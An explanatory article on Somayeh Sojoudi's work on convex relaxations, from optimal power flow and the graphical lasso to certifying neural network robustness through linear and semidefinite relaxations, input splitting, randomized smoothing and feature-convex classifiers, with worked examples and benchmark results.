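# Somayeh Sojoudi on certifying neural network robustness and safe learning-based control

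## Who is Somayeh Sojoudi, and what does she say proofs can do for AI?

Somayeh Sojoudi is an Iranian and American electrical engineer and an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences and the Department of Mechanical Engineering. She works on optimization, the mathematics of finding the best choice that satisfies a set of constraints, and control theory, the study of how to steer a changing system (a car, an aircraft, a power grid) using measurements of it. In recent years she and her students have applied both to neural networks, programs that learn a task by adjusting many numerical weights to fit examples. A neural network can give a wrong answer when its input is changed too slightly for a person to notice. Much of the group's work is on methods for proving that no change of a given kind will cause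 such an error.

Sojoudi earned her first degree at Shahed University in Tehran and a master's at Concordia University in Montreal. In Glazer's interview *Clarity of Thought* (2020), she recalls hesitating between electronics and control for the master's and deciding by reading advanced books on control. She received her doctorate in control and dynamical systems from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 2013, under John Doyle. She then worked with neurologists and neuroscientists at NYU Langone Medical Center, partly on epilepsy, before joining Berkeley. The IEEE, a professional society for electrical engineers, named her a Fellow in its 2026 class, according to the IEEE Systems Council's profile *Somayeh Sojoudi*.

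### From power grids to neural networks

Her approach to neural networks comes from earlier work on power grids and on statistical models of the brain. In both areas, she took a problem that was too hard or too slow to solve directly, replaced it with an easier one, and proved when the easier one gives the right answer.

The grid problem, called optimal power flow, is to decide how much each generator should produce to minimize total cost while keeping the network within its physical limits. The power flow equations are quadratic, which generally makes the problem nonconvex. In a convex problem, a point that no small step can improve is the best point overall, and Zhang, Josz and Sojoudi say this is why engineers can solve convex problems so reliably. A nonconvex problem can have many false optima. Optimal power flow is also NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves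 every case without the running time becoming impractically long as the grid grows.

In her Caltech dissertation, *Mathematical Study of Complex Networks*, Sojoudi (2013) proposed a convex relaxation, an easier problem that allows every real solution and some physically impossible ones. She proved that the relaxation solves the original problem exactly for any grid without loops, and for grids with loops if they have enough phase shifters, devices that adjust how power divides between lines. Both results assume that generators may deliver more power than customers ask for, but a later part of the dissertation replaces this assumption with a mild one about angles in the network. Operators already had approximations, but according to *Convex Relaxation of Optimal Power Flow, Part I* (2014), they had no way to check that a solution was the best one possible until convex relaxation gave them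 one.

Sojoudi and Javad Lavaei won a 2015 prize for young researchers for a paper that extends such results to a broad class of nonlinear problems. INFORMS (2015), the operations research society, wrote in its citation that the physics of power grids makes large classes of these problems solvable in polynomial time. Sojoudi told Glazer that grid operators solve an optimization problem every five minutes with heuristics, procedures that tend to work but carry no guarantee. She said better methods could save billions of dollars a year, a figure from a study she did with colleagues. The industry had not yet adopted the methods in 2020, and she attributed the delay to the layers of state and federal regulation.

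The statistical work concerned graphical models, which map which quantities in a system depend directly on which others, such as which parts of the brain interact. The graphical lasso, a common way to estimate such a map, requires solving a very large optimization problem. Fattahi and Sojoudi (2017), in *Graphical Lasso and Thresholding*, compared it with a crude shortcut that computes how strongly each pair of quantities varies together, keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. They proved that the shortcut finds the same map under conditions that involve only the data and the chosen cutoff, one of which is a sufficient gap between the values kept and the values dropped. For maps without loops, they derived an explicit formula for the full solution. For maps with loops, the formula is approximate, and its error shrinks exponentially as the shortest loop gets longer. Their method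 handled a matrix of 80,000 by 80,000 entries in under 30 minutes on a laptop, while competing methods had not converged after four hours.

In these two cases, solving the easier, relaxed problem gives the exact answer when the conditions hold. For neural networks, a relaxation usually gives only a bound on the true answer, and sometimes a loose one. But a bound can be enough to answer the question that Sojoudi's group asks.

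### What a robustness certificate proves

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses to make a model give a wrong answer. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces a well-known example in which faint noise on a photograph of a panda leads a network to label it a gibbon. It also shows a stickered stop sign that people still read easily but networks can misread.

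No proof covers every possible change to an input, so each one starts with a threat model, which is the set of changes it does cover. A common threat model allows each pixel's value to change by at most a small amount. This includes faint noise over a whole picture but not stickers, which change a few pixels by a lot.

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class, and the prediction holds against that rival while the margin is positive. Write $f(x)$ for the list of scores that the network gives to an input $x$, and let $c$ be a list with 1 in the place of the predicted class, −1 in the place of the rival and 0 everywhere else. The margin is then $c^\top f(x)$. Certification means finding its smallest value over the set $\mathcal{X}$ of allowed inputs:

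$$p^\star = \inf_{x \in \mathcal{X}} c^\top f(x)$$

If $p^\star$ is zero or more, no allowed change can raise the rival's score above the predicted class's. Proving this for every rival gives a robustness certificate, a proof that no input change within the threat model alters the model's answer. The usual definition counts a tie, where the margin is exactly zero, as safe. Some of the group's papers, including *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021), reverse the sign and use the equivalent condition that a maximum is at most zero.

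The minimum is hard to find because of the units inside the network. A very common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. For a fixed pattern of units that are on and off, the network is a linear function and the minimum is easy to find, but $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so verification presents the same kind of obstacle as optimal power flow. They tested their algorithm on an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, a family of networks with 300 ReLUs each, where checking every pattern could mean about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases. The algorithm postpones splitting the problem into cases and often avoids it. They used it to prove several properties,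 for instance that the network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, but they still expected poor performance in the worst case.

Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi concentrate on methods that don't require computing $p^\star$. One method encloses the set of outputs the network can produce in a larger, convex set and minimizes the margin over that set instead. Since the larger set contains every possible output, its minimum $p'$ cannot be higher than $p^\star$. If $p'$ is zero or more, so is $p^\star$, which completes the proof.

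A toy example shows how a relaxation can succeed or fail. Take one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two ReLUs, $a = \max(0, x)$ and $b = \max(0, -x)$, and a margin of $2.5 - a - b$. Only one of the units can be on at a time, so $a + b$ never exceeds 1 and the true minimum margin is 1.5. A crude relaxation lets each unit vary independently from 0 to 1. This allows the impossible case $a = b = 1$ and gives a lower bound of 0.5, which is too low but still positive, so it proves the network is robust. If the margin is instead $1.5 - a - b$, the network is still robust, with a true minimum of 0.5, but the relaxation gives −0.5 and proves nothing. The relaxation gap, the difference between the true worst case and the bound, is 1 in both cases. As Ma and Sojoudi (2020) point out in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, a failed relaxation doesn't show whether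 the network is unsafe or the bound is just loose.

### Her case for provable guarantees

Sojoudi's public remarks on why such proofs matter are brief and have changed little over the years. In the 2020 interview, she began by saying that power grids and transport systems increasingly depend on computation to make decisions in real time, so the computational tools have to be reliable as well as efficient. She said her group develops methods with "provable guarantees so that they can be used for safety-critical applications". She was speaking of algorithms in general, and machine learning was one of several applications.

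Sojoudi used neural networks as her first example in a talk on 4 May 2022. Her abstract, in the University of Hawaii's announcement *Computational Methods for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), begins by complaining that practitioners design heuristics for particular applications, that the theory behind them "remain[s] a mystery", and that this limits their use in safety-critical systems. She then proposes to certify networks by splitting the set of allowed inputs into parts, and to train robust ones using convex problems. The same complaint opens her abstract in Purdue University's *Computational Methods for Solving Non-convex Machine Learning Problems* (2023) and an undated IEEE Systems Council lecture, *Efficient Computational Methods for Large-Scale Safety-critical Systems*, where the leading example is the graphical lasso. Her view of AI thus applies a view she holds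 about algorithms in general.

Machine learning had become central to Sojoudi's work by the time of her keynote for IEEE's systems engineering symposium in Perugia in October 2024 (IEEE, 2024). In her abstract, in the IEEE Systems Council's *ISSE 2024*, she names autonomous driving and power systems as areas where robustness is critical. She says researchers can either build new kinds of model that come with a proof of robustness or use optimization to certify existing ones.

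Sojoudi's claims here are fairly modest. She holds that missing theory limits where people can use a method. She does not claim in any of these remarks that a proof is enough to make a system safe, or that AI in general should wait for proofs.

Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi make the fullest argument in their 2022 survey. They write that machine learning systems in the real world should be reliable at all times, even in the worst case, and that working as expected most of the time is insufficient. High accuracy on ordinary test data does not establish that reliability, because an attacker picks the input, and surviving known attacks does not establish it either. They describe an "arms race" in which every new defense seems to prompt an attack that defeats it. For example, some networks are trained on inputs perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step in the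 direction that raises the network's error. These networks resist single-step attacks but still fail against attacks that take several steps. Researchers turned to certificates in response, since a certificate holds against every attack within the threat model, including those not yet invented.

A certificate applies only within its threat model. One that covers faint noise doesn't cover stickers on a stop sign, and outside the covered set the race between attacks and defenses continues. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi treat distribution shift as a separate problem: the inputs a model meets in use may differ from its training data, for example because the developers trained it in a simulation. Anderson and colleagues observed in the 2021 paper that a certificate against an adversary also covers random noise confined to the same set of inputs. This worst-case approach is cautious, since a single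 failing input can rule out a certificate even if it would almost never occur by chance.

Ma and Sojoudi make a stronger claim in the abstract of their 2020 paper. They write that neural networks "still cannot be used in safety-critical systems" for lack of efficient techniques to certify their robustness. They use this claim to motivate a new method, but taken literally it goes too far, since Katz and colleagues had already proved properties of the collision avoidance prototype in 2017. Sojoudi and her co-authors are also more hopeful in the 2022 survey, where they say that guarantees from randomized smoothing, which classifies by the average prediction over many noisy copies of an input, make it possible to use smoothed models in safety-critical systems with confidence. The 2020 claim is easier to defend if it is about scale, because proofs existed for small networks but there were no relaxations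 that were both tight and quick on large ones.

Sojoudi does not appear to have taken a public position on AI regulation, on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) or on catastrophic risk from AI. ML Anthology's entry *Sojoudi, Somayeh* lists 34 of her papers up to 2026. None of the titles is about policy or catastrophe, though several recent ones are about language and image models. She uses the word "safety" in an engineering sense, to mean that a grid, a vehicle or a classifier stays within specified limits.

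### Open problems

Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi close their survey by noting that, as of 2022, nobody had a unified theory of why deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. They mention several candidate explanations: that networks memorize their training data, pick up surface statistics of images instead of more abstract content, or learn features that are not robust. A theory would also have to explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another trained on the same data. They also ask for a standard way to evaluate defenses, because developers report success against some attacks while their defenses fail against others.

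Two more problems concern certification itself. For networks with units other than ReLUs, no optimization-based method was both tight enough to give meaningful guarantees and fast enough for ImageNet, a large photo collection that researchers use as a standard test. Randomized smoothing did work at that scale, but nobody could choose the best noise for each input in large datasets without using heuristics.

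Tighter verification methods are still slower in 2026, even for ReLU networks. In one benchmark in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), a semidefinite program (SDP), which is a tight but slow relaxation, certified 86.15% of the test images and took 329 minutes per image on average. A second-order cone program, a faster relaxation, took about 19 seconds per image and certified 52.31%. A linear program (LP), the simplest of the three, certified 12.31%. A strong attack failed on 90% of the images, so the true share of robust images is between 86.15% and 90%. For at least a third of all the images, then, the network was robust but the second-order cone program failed to certify it. The fastest cascade, which combines several verifiers, certified the same share as the SDP in 45 minutes per image.

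## How does her group certify a neural network that is already trained?

Most of the group's certification methods start from one of two relaxations that other researchers developed, a linear program (LP) or a semidefinite program (SDP). Sojoudi and her students try to shrink the relaxation gap, mainly by splitting the set of allowed inputs into parts and bounding the margin on each part.

### The linear relaxation

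Suppose that over all the allowed inputs, the number $y$ that enters a ReLU stays between a negative bound $l$ and a positive bound $u$. The LP lets the unit's output $z$ lie anywhere in the triangle between the ReLU's graph, which bends at zero, and the straight line that joins its two ends:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge y, \qquad z \le \frac{u\,(y-l)}{u-l}$$

All three conditions are linear, so a standard solver can find the smallest margin they allow. If $y$ cannot change sign, the triangle shrinks to a line and the relaxation is exact at that unit.

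For example, a network might have one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and a margin of $0.2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$. The margin is 0.2 for negative $x$ and $0.2 + x$ for positive $x$, so its true minimum is 0.2 and the network is robust. But at $x = 0$ the first unit's triangle reaches up to 0.5 while the second unit's output can stay at 0, so the LP's bound is −0.3, which is too low to certify the network. Splitting the inputs at $x = 0$ and solving an LP on each half fixes this. Neither unit's input changes sign within a half, so each triangle reduces to a line and the LP gives exactly 0.2 on both halves.

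The same trick works for any network with one hidden layer. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a much revised version of the group's 2021 paper, proves that the LP becomes exact if the splits follow every boundary where a unit turns on or off. With $n$ units this can take $2^n$ LPs, so in practice one can split on only a few units. The paper also proves that choosing the units that shrink the gap the most is NP-hard.

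They therefore choose the split that minimizes an upper bound on the gap, which has a simple formula. In practice they score each unit by

$$w \cdot \frac{u\,|l|}{u-l}$$

and split on the unit with the highest score. Here $w$ is how strongly the unit's output lowers the margin, or zero if it raises it, and the fraction is the height of the triangle at $y = 0$. In the example, the first unit scores 0.5 and the second scores 0. The split on the first unit removes a gap of exactly 0.5.

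Anderson and colleagues compared this rule with filtered smart branching, which quickly estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual verification competition from 2021 to 2023, used filtered smart branching. The comparison covered networks with one hidden layer on three tasks: diagnosing breast cancer from 30 measurements, reading handwritten digits (MNIST, 784 pixels) and classifying small color photographs (CIFAR-10, 3,072 values). Their rule certified at least as many inputs as filtered smart branching at every perturbation size and number of splits they tried. At best, it raised the percentage certified by about 10 points on the cancer data and 20 points on each image dataset. They tested only 15 inputs per network, so a 20-point gain is three inputs.

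The group extends the rule to deeper networks by treating the most active unit in each hidden layer as the predicted class and the next most active as the rival, but they have no proof that the rule is optimal in any sense for these networks. On large benchmarks, this version did about as well as the best existing rules.

### The semidefinite relaxation

The LP relaxes each unit separately, so it doesn't capture how units depend on one another. In 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed an SDP that captures some of these dependencies. It starts from the fact that $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ exactly when $z \ge 0$, $z \ge y$ and $z(z - y) = 0$. The last condition forces $z$ to be either 0 or $y$, but its products $z^2$ and $zy$ make the problem nonconvex.

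The next step, called lifting, is to put all the products into a matrix:

$$G = \begin{bmatrix}1\\y\\z\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&y&z\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1&y&z\\y&y^2&yz\\z&yz&z^2\end{bmatrix}$$

Treating each matrix entry as a separate variable makes the condition $z^2 = yz$ linear, since it only requires the entries for $z^2$ and $yz$ to be equal. To ensure that the entries are products of $y$ and $z$, the matrix must also have no negative eigenvalues and have rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. Only the rank condition is nonconvex, and dropping it gives the SDP. If the solution has rank one anyway, the bound is exact. Otherwise, the entry for $y^2$, for instance, may be larger than the actual square of $y$. For a whole network, one large matrix covers all the inputs and units.

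An example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, shows the benefit. Let the margin be $2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, whose true minimum is 0.5. The LP allows both units to reach 1.5 at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, so its bound is −0.5. But the squares of $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ always add up to $2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$, which is at most 4. The SDP preserves this relation and gives a bound of $1.5 - \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.09, which is just enough for a certificate. The SDP doesn't always improve on the LP, and in the earlier example with one input, both give a bound of −0.3.

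Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, proved that the SDP is exact for one hidden layer under certain conditions and explained why it is usually loose for several layers. The proof concerns a modified problem in which the attacker must bring the network's output within a set distance of a target. Anderson and colleagues later found that splitting the inputs improved the SDP even on a network with one hidden layer, and concluded that practical networks may not meet conditions for exactness.

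Ma and Sojoudi set out to recover what the SDP loses in deep networks. Let $x$ now stand for the list of all inputs and unit outputs, and let $X$ be the part of the matrix that stands for their products. A true solution has $X = xx^\top$. The SDP requires only that $X - xx^\top$ have no negative eigenvalues, so $X$ can be too large but not too small. The condition that would stop it from being too large is nonconvex. A standard remedy is to multiply existing linear constraints together to get new convex ones, but Ma and Sojoudi proved that this adds nothing here, because the SDP already implies the results. They instead approximate the missing condition with what they call non-convex cuts, added in rounds:

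1. Solve the SDP and find the directions in which $X$ exceeds $xx^\top$ the most.
2. Take the component $v$ of $x$ along one of these directions and divide its range into equal intervals. On each interval, replace the curve $v^2$ with the straight line between its ends. This gives one linear condition per interval, and a true solution always meets at least one of them.
3. "At least one of these" is not a convex condition. So solve a helper LP to look for a single linear inequality that holds whichever interval applies, but that the current solution violates.
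4. Add that inequality to the SDP and solve it again.

The bound never gets worse from one round to the next, and it approaches the true value as the numbers of rounds and intervals go to infinity. Ma and Sojoudi tested up to ten rounds on networks that classify iris flowers, a small textbook dataset. The plain SDP certified every flower with 5 hidden layers and none with 10 or 15. With the cuts, they certified 80% at 10 layers. At 15 layers, where they halved the allowed perturbation, they certified 60% with a coarse division into intervals and 100% with a finer one. Each flower took 143 to 166 seconds at 10 layers, more than half of it spent on the helper LP. The cuts clearly make the SDP more effective on deep networks, but this is a long time for such a small problem, and the worst-case running time is exponential.

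Splitting the inputs works for the SDP too. The SDP has no triangle to collapse, so Anderson and colleagues split the range of a single input value. They choose the input that can take the largest absolute value and prove that equal parts are best, in that they minimize an upper bound on how far the solution is from rank one. The guarantee is weak because their error bound improves on one half and stays the same on the other, while a certificate needs both halves to pass. The experimental result is more encouraging. The split SDP certified up to about 20% more inputs on the breast cancer network than the LP with either splitting rule. *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, by Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, also combines an SDP with splitting, and its method can provably close the gap completely.

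### Exact answers from min-max representations

In 2023, Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi instead rewrote the network to make the exact problem convex. The margin of a ReLU network is a continuous function made of linear pieces, and every such function equals a minimum of maxima of linear functions. For example, $1 - |x|$ is the minimum of $1 - x$ and $1 + x$. They then replaced the search for the worst input with a search for the worst probability distribution over inputs, which is easier because the average of any function over a distribution is linear in the distribution. They proved that, under some technical conditions, the optimal distribution uses only finitely many inputs and yields a worst-case input for the original problem. The method thus gives the exact margin and an actual attack without splitting.

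The min-max form of a large trained network may have far too many pieces to write down, because the network has so many possible on-off patterns. So the method is better suited to small networks, or to models that developers build in min-max form from the start.

### Can these methods handle large networks?

The main objection to this line of work is that it scales poorly, and the group accepts much of this criticism. In their 2022 survey, Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi write that SDPs do not generally suit large networks and that bound propagation with branching outperforms them. In *SDP-CROWN* (2025), Chiu, Chen and colleagues explain that the time to solve an SDP grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. They consider SDPs prohibitively slow above about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and special hardware.

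Bound propagation is faster because it replaces the LP solver with substitution. It puts one straight line above each ReLU and one below, and carries these lines through the network. In the example with one input, the first unit's output is at most $(x + 1)/2$, and the second's is at least $2\alpha x$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Substituting both into the margin gives

$$\text{margin} \ge -0.3 + (2\alpha - 0.5)\,x$$

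With $\alpha = 1$ the bound is a poor −1.8, but with $\alpha = 0.25$ it is −0.3, the same as the LP bound. A program can tune many such slopes at once on a graphics processor (GPU), then split on units and repeat.

Bound propagation works well when each input value can vary independently within its own limits, but badly when the threat model limits the length of the change (the square root of the sum of squares). The allowed changes then form a ball, which bound propagation encloses in a box. The box's corners are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the center as the ball's surface, where $n$ is the number of input values, or about 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

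Chiu and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, use an SDP to derive a better linear bound for the ball. They keep the slopes that bound propagation found and use the SDP's formula to raise the constant term. This adds one parameter per layer, whereas a full SDP needs about $n^2$ for a layer of $n$ neurons. On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, they verified 63.5% of test images at 73 seconds each. Three leading bound propagation methods verified between 2.5% and 6%, and took up to 289 seconds. However, those methods were a weak comparison for this threat model. A crude calculation, which multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a change, verified 47.5% in almost no time. The improvement from 47.5% to 63.5% is more informative, and it suggests that on large networks SDPs are more useful for deriving formulas that are quick to compute than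 as problems to solve in full.

Bound propagation also did well in the latest verification competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344.0 points. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came a close second with 2,278.6. PyRAT, from France's atomic energy commission, was third with 1,813.6. The best tools combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branching, or splitting, which Sojoudi's group has studied for both relaxations. None of the 13 entrants' descriptions mentions an SDP.

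Even the winner, α,β-CROWN, still struggles with fairly small image classifiers. For a new benchmark, Kaulen ran it on six convolutional networks trained with methods meant to make them certifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images overall, and on 14.33% of images for the hardest network. The verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from α,β-CROWN that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. They hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

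### Certification under random noise

Sampling avoids the problem of scale, because it only requires running the network. Anderson and Sojoudi developed a sampling method for inputs with random noise. It gives a lower bound on the probability that the network's output is safe, whatever the distribution of the noise. They start with a chance constraint, which requires a safety condition to hold with at least a stated probability, and replace it with conditions on a finite number of samples.

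A simple case shows the logic. Draw $N$ noisy inputs at random, run the network on each and take the lowest margin as the bound. This bound can fail on more than 1% of noisy inputs only if all $N$ samples miss the 1% with the lowest margins. The probability of that is at most $(1 - 0.01)^N$. Requiring

$$(1 - 0.01)^N \le 0.001$$

gives $N = 688$. So if all 688 margins are positive, one can say with 99.9% confidence that the network errs on at most 1% of noisy inputs. The number of samples is the same for a network of any size. Lowering the permitted failure rate to 0.01% takes about 69,000 samples.

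This guarantee is much weaker than a worst-case proof. It holds only if the noise in use has the same distribution as the noise in the test, and it allows some failures. Suppose a network errs on one noisy input in 100,000. The 688 samples would miss the error more than 99% of the time, and the statement about 1% would still be true. That error rate may be acceptable for a sensor with well-understood noise, but an attacker can search for an input that makes the network fail.

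## How does her group build classifiers that are easier to certify?

Sojoudi's group has developed variants of randomized smoothing, as well as other classifiers whose structure makes a certificate quick to compute. The sampling method measures how external noise affects an existing network, while randomized smoothing changes the classifier by deliberately adding noise and also gives a guarantee against an attacker.

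### Randomized smoothing

To classify an input, smoothing makes many copies of it and adds random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. It then averages the scores, between 0 and 1, that the network gives each class, and picks the class with the highest average. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two highest averages. Building on a 2019 result by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, researchers proved that the answer has a certified radius of

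$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is about 0.64. No change of that length or less alters the answer.

The formula works because moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, so the averages can change only gradually. A move of length $d$ can lower $\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$ and raise $\Phi^{-1}(p_2)$ by at most $d/\sigma$ each, so the prediction cannot change while $2d/\sigma$ is less than the original gap between the two values. The argument doesn't depend on what is inside the network, which helps explain why smoothing works at the scale of ImageNet.

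Smoothing estimates its averages from samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability, and each input requires thousands of runs of the network. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes smoothing as the strongest certification method of its day but identifies its running time as the main weakness. Smoothing can also reduce accuracy. As $\sigma$ grows, the classifier approaches one that is perfectly robust but useless because it gives every input the same answer.

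Anderson and Sojoudi (2022), in *Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing*, trace the loss of accuracy to noise that takes no account of the data. If the score is a linear function of the input, for instance, noise with an average of zero cancels out and smoothing changes nothing. They instead shift each input toward its true class. The classifier doesn't know the true class, so it guesses that of the nearest example in a small stored set. For two classes, with a score $g(x)$ whose sign decides the answer, the new score is

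$$g(x) + \gamma\, \hat{y}(x)\, \lVert \nabla g(x) \rVert_*$$

Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the guess, 1 or −1, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the shift. The last factor is the dual norm of the gradient, the most that a change of size one can raise a linear function with that gradient. This score needs no sampling and has an explicit certified radius, within which neither its sign nor the class of the nearest stored example changes.

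On a synthetic dataset of two spirals, the average certified radius and the accuracy both rose. For images, Anderson and Sojoudi measured accuracy under attack. They trained a network to tell the digit 8 from other digits and stored just ten examples. With heavy noise, ordinary smoothing fell to 50% accuracy, which is chance level, while the biased version approached the accuracy of the nearest-example rule. At milder settings, the biased version also stayed accurate under stronger attacks than ordinary smoothing did. They acknowledge that the nearest-example rule may have resisted the attacks partly because the attacks targeted the original network, so the image results are weaker evidence than the certified radii. The method handles only two classes.

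Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, keep the ordinary noise but first remove directions in which the training images hardly vary. For CIFAR-10 they keep 450 directions out of 3,072. They smooth in this smaller space, then rebuild an approximate image and classify it. If the columns of $U$ are the directions kept and $R$ is the certified radius in the smaller space, the guarantee covers every change $\delta$ with

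$$\lVert U^\top \delta \rVert \le R$$

A change entirely in the removed directions has $U^\top\delta = 0$, so it cannot affect the answer however large it is.

Ordinary networks are vulnerable to attacks in those directions. Attacks limited to directions with about 1% of the variation in CIFAR-10 succeeded about as often as unrestricted attacks if they could change each pixel about four times as much. Projection removes the weakness and lowers accuracy only slightly, from 87.8% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 91.4% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

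Pfrommer and colleagues measure the gain by the volume of the certified region. On CIFAR-10 the median volume was $10^{-3175}$, against $10^{-4377}$ for ordinary smoothing. This is an improvement of 1,202 orders of magnitude, but spread over 3,072 dimensions it is a factor of about 2.5 in each. The radius in the directions kept was similar to that of ordinary smoothing, so protection against an attacker who changes the visible content of a picture is about the same.

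### Feature-convex networks

Most certification research aims to protect every class, but many attackers want only one kind of misclassification. *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks* (Pfrommer, 2023) gives the example of someone writing a phishing email, who wants the filter to accept it and has no reason to make a harmless email look like spam. The same is true of malware and financial fraud. In these cases, a defender needs certificates for only one sensitive class, which leaves more freedom in designing the classifier.

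Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, use that freedom to make the score convex. Their classifier applies a simple feature map $\varphi$ to the input, then a convex network $g$, and predicts the sensitive class when $g(\varphi(x))$ is positive. They keep $g$ convex by using ReLUs and allowing negative weights only in the first layer and in direct connections from the input.

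A convex function never falls below any of its tangents. Write $z = \varphi(x)$ for the features of the original input and $z'$ for those of the changed input. Then

$$g(z') \ge g(z) + \nabla g(z)^\top (z' - z)$$

The feature map has a Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that a change of size $\lVert\delta\rVert$ in the input moves the features by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert$. The score can therefore fall by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert$ times the dual norm of the gradient, and it stays positive for every change smaller than

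$$r(x) = \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{L\,\lVert \nabla g(\varphi(x)) \rVert_*}$$

With a score of 1.2, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a gradient norm of 3, the radius is 0.4. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Inputs in the other class, which have negative scores, get no certificate, because a tangent limits how far a convex function can fall but not how far it can rise.

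Without a feature map, the inputs in the unprotected class must form a convex region, with no holes or dents. The classifier then cannot separate the two classes if the unprotected one surrounds the sensitive one. For their hardest task, Pfrommer and colleagues give the network both $x - \mu$ and $|x - \mu|$, where $\mu$ is the average color in the dataset. This feature map allows regions that are not convex, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 2 for any of the usual measures of change.

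They ran tests on four tasks and set each classifier's threshold so that its accuracy was about the same on both classes. The table compares the results with those of smoothing with normal noise.

| Task | Accuracy, feature-convex | Accuracy, smoothing | Seconds per certificate, feature-convex | Seconds per certificate, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 8 (MNIST) | 99.0% | 99.8% | 0.0016 | 2.2 |
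| Malware (Malimg) | 97.9% | 98.0% | 0.0030 | 111.9 |
| Shirts and T-shirts (Fashion-MNIST) | 83.1% | 80.5% | 0.0018 | 2.4 |
| Cats and dogs (CIFAR-10) | 68.0% | 65.0% | 0.0018 | 5.8 |

The certified radii were best when the threat model limits the total change summed over all pixels. They then matched or beat those of every rival method on all four tasks, and on malware they were about 100 times as large as those of smoothing. The dual norm in this case is the largest entry of the gradient, which tends to shrink in bigger images because each pixel matters less. When the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change, the radii were generally slightly smaller than those of smoothing with Gaussian noise. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, a specialized network did much better on the digits and shirts, but it could not learn to tell cats from dogs.

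In the malware result, each pixel stands for one byte of a file, so a radius of $r$ means that an attacker can rewrite any $r$ bytes without making the classifier miss the malware. The dataset contained no harmless files because of licensing restrictions, so the network was trained to separate one family of malware, which stood in for the harmless class, from 24 others. Pfrommer and colleagues also point out that an attacker can reorder unrelated instructions, which changes many bytes but not what the program does. They expect little immediate practical impact.

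The other limit is accuracy, which is visible when the classifier must tell cats from dogs. Random guessing would score 50%, and a rival design whose layers cannot amplify a change in their input reached 76.1%, also with certificates. Some of the loss comes from a training penalty on steep gradients. In Anderson (2024), *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation*, a dissertation supervised by Sojoudi, accuracy falls from 72.6% with no penalty to 65.8% with the strongest one, but the radii grow. Removing the feature map also lowers accuracy, from 72.6% to 60.2%.

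In principle, a convex network could do much better, at least on its training data. Such a network can fit two sets of images perfectly if some convex region contains all of one set and none of the other. Pfrommer and colleagues tried to rebuild each of the 5,000 cat pictures as a weighted average of the 5,000 dog pictures, and failed badly every time. The region of all such averages is convex and contains none of the cat pictures, so some convex network classifies every training picture correctly. The one they trained without a feature map reached only 73.4% accuracy on the training data and 57.3% on new pictures. They posed finding the perfect one as an open problem.

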